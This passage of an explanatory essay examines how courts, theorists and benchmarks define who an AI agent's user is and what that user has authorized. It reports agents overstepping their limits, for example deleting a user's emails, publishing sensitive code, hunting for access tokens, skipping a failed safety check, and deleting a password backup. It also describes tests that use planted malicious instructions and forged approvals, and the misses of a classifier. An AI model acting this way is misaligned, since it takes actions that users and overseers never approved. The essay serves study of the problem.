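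Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge then removed part of the complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). So the courts are still deciding when Perplexity, rather than its customer, is the one who accesses Amazon.

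### Whether the judges disagreed about "user"

Chesney and the appeal judges considered largely the same conduct. A customer asked for something, a browser on the customer's computer visited Amazon, and Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for what to do there. Chesney classified this as access by Perplexity, but the appeals court classified it as access by the customer. Even with a complete record of every message between the three sets of computers, an observer could not have known which classification was legally correct.

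This is some evidence that knowing more facts need not settle what an institutional term means, but the case is an imperfect test. Chesney's order was short and focused on authorization, and the appeals court held that the order's analysis of access was mistaken. McCarthy had called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents. So the two rulings may not be equally careful answers to the same question. The facts are also still in dispute. If Amazon is right that Perplexity misled the appeals court, or the trade group is right about how much control Perplexity had, better information might have brought the judges closer to agreement.

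A defender of shared concepts could reply, with good reason, that the judges disagreed about "access" under a statute, not about what a user is. Both courts called the Amazon customer "the user", and neither had trouble identifying that person. The rule of lenity only guides judges when wording is unclear, so it has no bearing on how people understand users. The appeals court said its holding was limited to "access" in the CFAA, so another law could give a different result without anyone changing their concept of a user.

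The case therefore gives little reason to think that a capable agent would lack the concept. But a rule that requires a user's approval still faces the difficulty of attributing an act to someone. Suppose an employee tells a personal AI assistant to "deal with my requests for approval". When the company's agent asks to send records to an outside auditor, the assistant clicks "approve". On reasoning like the appeals court's, the employee has approved with the help of a tool. On reasoning like Chesney's, the assistant has acted with the employee's permission, and the company still has to say whether it accepts such approvals. Even if everyone agrees on who the employee is and what the assistant did, the rule's author may not have considered which description should count.

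Ordinary meaning also settled only part of the case. The appeals court cited a dictionary that defines "whoever" as "the person who", which helped to exclude the Assistant. This did not help the court choose between the customer and Perplexity, because a legal definition it also cited counts companies as persons. To choose between them, the court had to decide which had gained entry, and it supported its answer with the purpose of the law and the consequences for customers.

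The same difficulty arises under other laws. In comments that follow McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision's remote video recorder. When a customer pressed a button, Cablevision's equipment stored a copy of the programme, and the court held that the customer had made the copy. But in a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as Goldman understands the murky facts, supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and helped them avoid being blocked. The court held RMG responsible even though the brokers ran the software. Goldman concludes that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online. The two cases don't directly contradict each other, because they involved different laws and different degrees of help from the supplier, but they suggest that the trouble in *Amazon v. Perplexity* wasn't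 only due to one badly worded statute.

### Kosoy's attempt to define the user without institutions

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has tried to define the user without relying on logins, laws or labels. Kosoy's 2022 proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), is meant for an extremely capable AI system that has to work out whom it should help.

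The system begins by looking for agents in the world, and this requires a definition of an agent that does not mention human beings. Kosoy's is based on how hard it would be to do as well by chance. In simplified form, the intelligence of a candidate $H$ with respect to a goal $U$ is

$$g(H \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,V_U(\pi) \ge V_U(H)\,\big]$$

where $\pi$ is a way of behaving chosen at random, and $V_U$ measures how well a way of behaving achieves the goal on average. If one random behaviour in 1,024 would do at least as well as $H$, then $H$ scores 10 bits. A rock scores close to zero for most goals, because almost anything would achieve them as well as a rock does. A person who regularly gets dinner on the table scores highly for that goal, because very few random sequences of movements produce a dinner.

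The system then looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have acted in a way that kept the AI system from ever running. The engineers who built the system are precursors because they could have stopped working on it, but a person who first hears of the system after it is running is not. The classification step separates the intended users from any other precursors. In the last step, the system estimates what those users want and helps them get it.

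The advantage of this definition over the four everyday candidates is that nobody, including the system itself, can change who caused the system to exist. A thief can take over a keyboard, a login or a role in a conversation, and a clerk can change the name of an account holder. Under this definition, the system could still be wrong about its own history, but it could not acquire a more convenient user by editing a record. A mind with no idea of employment or ownership could also apply the definition, provided it could work out what would have happened if others had acted differently.

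But the test would usually pick the wrong people for the example rule. If the AI system is the trained model, its precursors include engineers at the company that trained it, who have no authority over the office's customer records. If the system is one running session, its precursors include the employee who started it, but also the administrator who installed the software, the electrician who could have left the building without power, and the employee's parents, without whom the employee would not exist. The classification step would have to remove the people who were necessary but are not entitled to approve. That requires information about who is entitled, which is the institutional fact the definition was supposed to do without.

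A manager who joined the company during the session would not be a precursor, even if the company wanted that manager to approve every later transfer of records. A thief who started the session with a stolen password would be a precursor, and so would an employee who started it and was fired an hour later. The company could not change that employee's status while the session lasted.

PreDCA may still be a good answer to Kosoy's own question. A system powerful enough to reshape the world might need a user whom nobody can replace by seizing a keyboard, and it would work from an estimate of what that user wants instead of a list of permissions. But the company in the example needs to decide who may approve a transfer of records today. It must be able to change the answer when people are hired, promoted or dismissed, so it can't use a definition that depends only on the past.

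## Whether agents stay within what was "authorized"

Even when it is clear who may approve a transfer of records, an agent has to work out what that person's approval covers. Someone who writes "send the auditor this month's invoices" has authorized some messages and not others. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for, and a particular action is authorized only if the principal's words cover it.

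An agent may be able to do things it isn't authorized to do. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid access token, a kind of digital key, and still lack authority for a specific request. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a spending limit of $500 whose user says "pay $100 on my behalf". The limit would let the agent pay $499, but the user has authorized only $100. Sometimes the authorized amount also depends on facts outside the instruction. If the user says to pay a quarter of a balance and the balance turns out to be $400, the agent may pay $100 but not $101.

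Sharma and colleagues built a system in which each bank or shop works out from the user's request which call it should receive, and stops any other call until the user approves it. In their test, the system accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that did not match the request. However, the researchers assume the request is unambiguous, and agents have the most trouble with ambiguous requests.

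Authorization also differs from harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some of the messages and deleted others without asking. The deleted messages were promotions, so Emily has lost nothing of value and a test that looked for damage would have passed the agent, even though she had asked only for suggestions. A user can also authorize a harmful act, for example by insisting that the agent delete the only copy of a file.

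### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues built the AuthorizationBench test from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, which they found in news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, they recorded the principal's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would overstep it. In one case, the principal asks an agent to diagnose a code error and consult a forum, but not to post there. During the test, an agent overstepped by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

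The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the pressure on the agent, or whether overstepping would do direct harm. They left the forbidden actions technically possible and checked that agents could finish the tasks without them. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. A framework is the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out the actions it chooses.

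Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework. They overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as in runs where they did not (19.7%). The table shows four more comparisons.

| Runs compared | Share that overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
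| Overstepping would or would not do direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Agent did or did not ask the principal before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues drew their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each task includes some pressure to do so again. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one is therefore too strong. *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same rate, 19.51%, for coding agents on harmless requests, but its tasks were also designed to elicit this behaviour. Both rates are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often agents will overstep in an office.

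The malicious instructions were planted where the agent would find them, and either commanded the forbidden action or forged an approval for it. The ordinary pressures included vague requests, expired instructions still in the agent's memory, and colleagues without authority who called an extra step urgent. Across 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures misled agents more often than malicious instructions did, and this held for every model and framework. One possible reason is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas a colleague's request looks like a normal part of the job.

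The difference in the table could be due to chance, so it is not clear that agents took more care when overstepping would do harm. More than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm, and an evaluation that measured only damage would have missed those cases.

Agents that asked first overstepped less often, but this does not show that asking prevented overstepping, since cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. The researchers had also instructed the simulated principal to refuse every forbidden action that an agent proposed, whereas a real principal might answer slowly or approve without reading. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after it had overstepped, too late for the answer to help.

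Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, agents would have overstepped at least once in about 47% of the 720 agent-task pairs, but they did so in only 24.3%. The same agents therefore tended to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks, which suggests that the main cause was something misleading about those tasks rather than random lapses.

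### Where models and people draw the line

AuthorizationBench sets the boundaries of what is authorized in advance. To compare where models and people would draw them, Pochampally gave ten models the same DelegationBench scenarios that the three computer science students judged, and had each model judge them five times. Every scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. Most are in matched pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result.

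In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 p.m. One user has asked the agent to move the meeting, and the other has asked it to review the calendar for conflicts and report what it finds. Across the 12 such pairs, each model chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action. The students' votes for acting fell much less, from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases most students still said the agent should go ahead.

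When models only had to judge, they read permission more narrowly than the three students did. The students may have inferred that someone who asks about conflicts wants them fixed. Both readings use the concept of authorization but apply it to different actions. Three students are too few to show which reading most users would endorse.

The other features had less consistent effects. Models chose irreversible actions less often, by 17 to 63 points depending on the model. Higher stakes lowered the rate by 0 to 65 points, and an audience made almost no difference. Pochampally cautions that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

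Across all the scenarios with a majority label, the models agreed with the students 51% to 73% of the time. When two of the students gave the same answer, the third matched it 74% to 80% of the time. But this kind of agreement can come from a shortcut. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule based on words that suggest risk or missing information. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. Similarly, an agent that recognizes outsiders by their email addresses could do well on other cases but get the contractor wrong.

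The wording of the question also affected the results. Across five equivalent formats, one model's rate of choosing to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by no more than 4.2.

Agreement between people and models is also weak evidence in AuthorizationBench, where a person and an AI judge gave the same verdict on overstepping in 97 of 100 runs. The AI judge's instructions listed the forbidden actions, so the agreement shows that it could reliably apply a boundary someone else had drawn, but is little evidence that it would have drawn the same one. One of the three disagreements arose where the list left room for interpretation. A principal had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person thought this went beyond the request, but the AI judge treated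 the extra details as context.

### What the auto mode classifier misses

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode decides from the user's messages and the agent's commands whether the user has consented to what the agent is about to do. It has no list of forbidden actions for each task. Anthropic tested it on 52 overeager actions that agents had attempted in its employees' real sessions. The classifier let through about nine of them (17%), though the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions.

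In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that a command would overwrite shared work or delete something, but wrongly treated a remark by the user as permission. For example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but had not mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the user had only approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

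An incident at the company shows that the wording of a request may do little to establish what the user authorized. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's own machine, on a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. The request fits both readings, but wrongly deleting the server branches would do much more harm than wrongly leaving them, because other people may need them and might not be able to recover them.

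Auto mode's classifier is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Like the narrow reading that models gave in DelegationBench, this rule stops some actions that the user would have welcomed.

In other incidents, the user's words were not obviously ambiguous. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another tried again after a safety check failed before a software release, using an option that skipped the check. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager when the agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve of. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as when an agent wrongly believes that a branch is its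 own.

Authority can also become harder to trace when one agent acts as another's user, because every task the second agent gets looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the task is handed over, while it can still compare the task with what the person said.

### Why an agent oversteps

An agent that deletes the wrong branches may lack the concept of authorization. It may have the concept but misjudge what the user's words allow. Or it may be able to tell that the deletion goes too far and delete the branches anyway. Each explanation predicts different answers if someone questions the agent.

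| Explanation | Its verdict when only the permission changes | Its verdict on the act with which it oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the concept | Stays the same | Does not depend on permission |
| It misreads the scope | Changes when the evidence is clear | "Authorized" |
| It doesn't act on what it knows | Changes | "Not authorized" |

The second column describes an experiment from *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 50 scenarios pairs one operation, such as a particular refund, with four different sets of evidence about permission. Two sets permit the operation and two do not, for instance because someone has since withdrawn the permission. A reviewer that always allowed refunds, or always blocked them as risky, would be right only half the time. On the 160 test cases, the language model Qwen3.5-27B was right every time.

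The operation and its possible harm did not change, so the model must have used the evidence about permission. It also judged 99.1% of 1,215 requests correctly under formal access policies. In its only mistaken approval, it let a man named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Some models in DelegationBench also followed explicit policies almost perfectly. A missing concept of authorization is therefore unlikely to explain why capable current models overstep. However, all of these models learned from human writing, so the results do not show that a mind trained without it would form the concept.

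The auto mode classifier's errors are the clearest evidence that models misread the scope of a user's permission. The classifier has no task that approving a command would help it finish, so eagerness to help cannot explain why it mistook "Clean up the PR" for consent to a force-push. It correctly identified what the command would do but misinterpreted what the user had said.

The evidence from agents at work is harder to interpret. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches, and varied how clearly the instruction identified the target. When the instruction named a unique target, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", the figure was 8.6%. Agents were almost as willing to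 act on shared systems, where errors would spread, as on isolated ones.

Some of these agents may have believed they knew which object the user meant. But the agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, which suggests that they often noticed the ambiguity. An agent that sees several candidates and picks one has acted without an answer it could have requested, more than it has misread the instruction.

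Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, removed a statement of what the user consented to from 76 coding tasks and left everything else the same. One model in Claude Code overstepped on 0% of tasks with the statement and 17.1% without it, and two other models showed similar increases. In one scenario, several agents that were casually asked to tidy a folder deleted a backup that held the only copy of some passwords. The agents seem to have misjudged what they were allowed to do, since they did better when they could read the limits. However, the statement also reminds an agent that limits matter, so removing it could have made the agents less cautious without changing what they understood. The effect also shrank to 2.6 percentage points for the first model when the researchers varied several features of the tasks at once.

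The third explanation has some support from DelegationBench, in which models sought permission less often when acting than when judging. Even so, each model was more likely to carry out the actions it had more often judged permissible. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) suggests how a model's actions can differ from its judgements. In three open-weight models, information about whether an action was safe was still present when the model was about to act. But changing the models' internal activity in ways that reliably pushed their verdicts towards "block" had much less effect on which action they preferred. The study concerned safety, so its findings may not hold for permission.

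AuthorizationBench does not show how much of its 19.2% each of the three explanations accounts for, because it records what agents did, not what they thought the principal had authorized. Researchers could interrupt each run just before the forbidden act and ask the agent whether its principal had authorized that act. This would be imperfect, since the question might make the agent more careful.

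### Whether more capable models overstep less

There is some evidence that larger models judge permission better. Under the formal policies that Jing and colleagues used, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B was right on 69.4% of requests, not much better than the 63% it would have scored by approving everything. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers let only the larger model reason before answering. In a separate test on the plain-language cases, neither model reasoned first and both had to answer in a fixed format. The larger model approved none of the 80 forbidden operations in any of three runs, while the smaller one approved as many as six. The larger model also rejected five or six of the 80 valid operations in each run. The difference between the models is in the expected direction, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

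Agents' behavior shows no comparable trend. In AuthorizationBench, higher reasoning effort, which gives a model more opportunity to think about its instructions, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overstepping from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%. Agents' task completion rates were unrelated to how often they overstepped, but most combinations completed more than 90% of the tasks, so completion was a poor measure of differences in ability.

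A model that acts more readily can have higher rates of both correct actions and overstepping. Among the agents that Ji and colleagues tested, the one built on DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of correct, contained actions, at 36.8% of runs. It also overstepped most often, in 46.3% of runs, because it acted in 83% of them and almost never asked a question.

How often an agent oversteps can depend more on the framework it runs in than on the model. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops more often to ask whether to continue. Of three models tested, Sonnet had the highest rate in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A ranking of models by how well they respect authorization may therefore hold only for the framework used to measure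 it. None of these studies tested several generations of one model family on the same tasks, which would show more directly whether agents overstep less as they become more capable.
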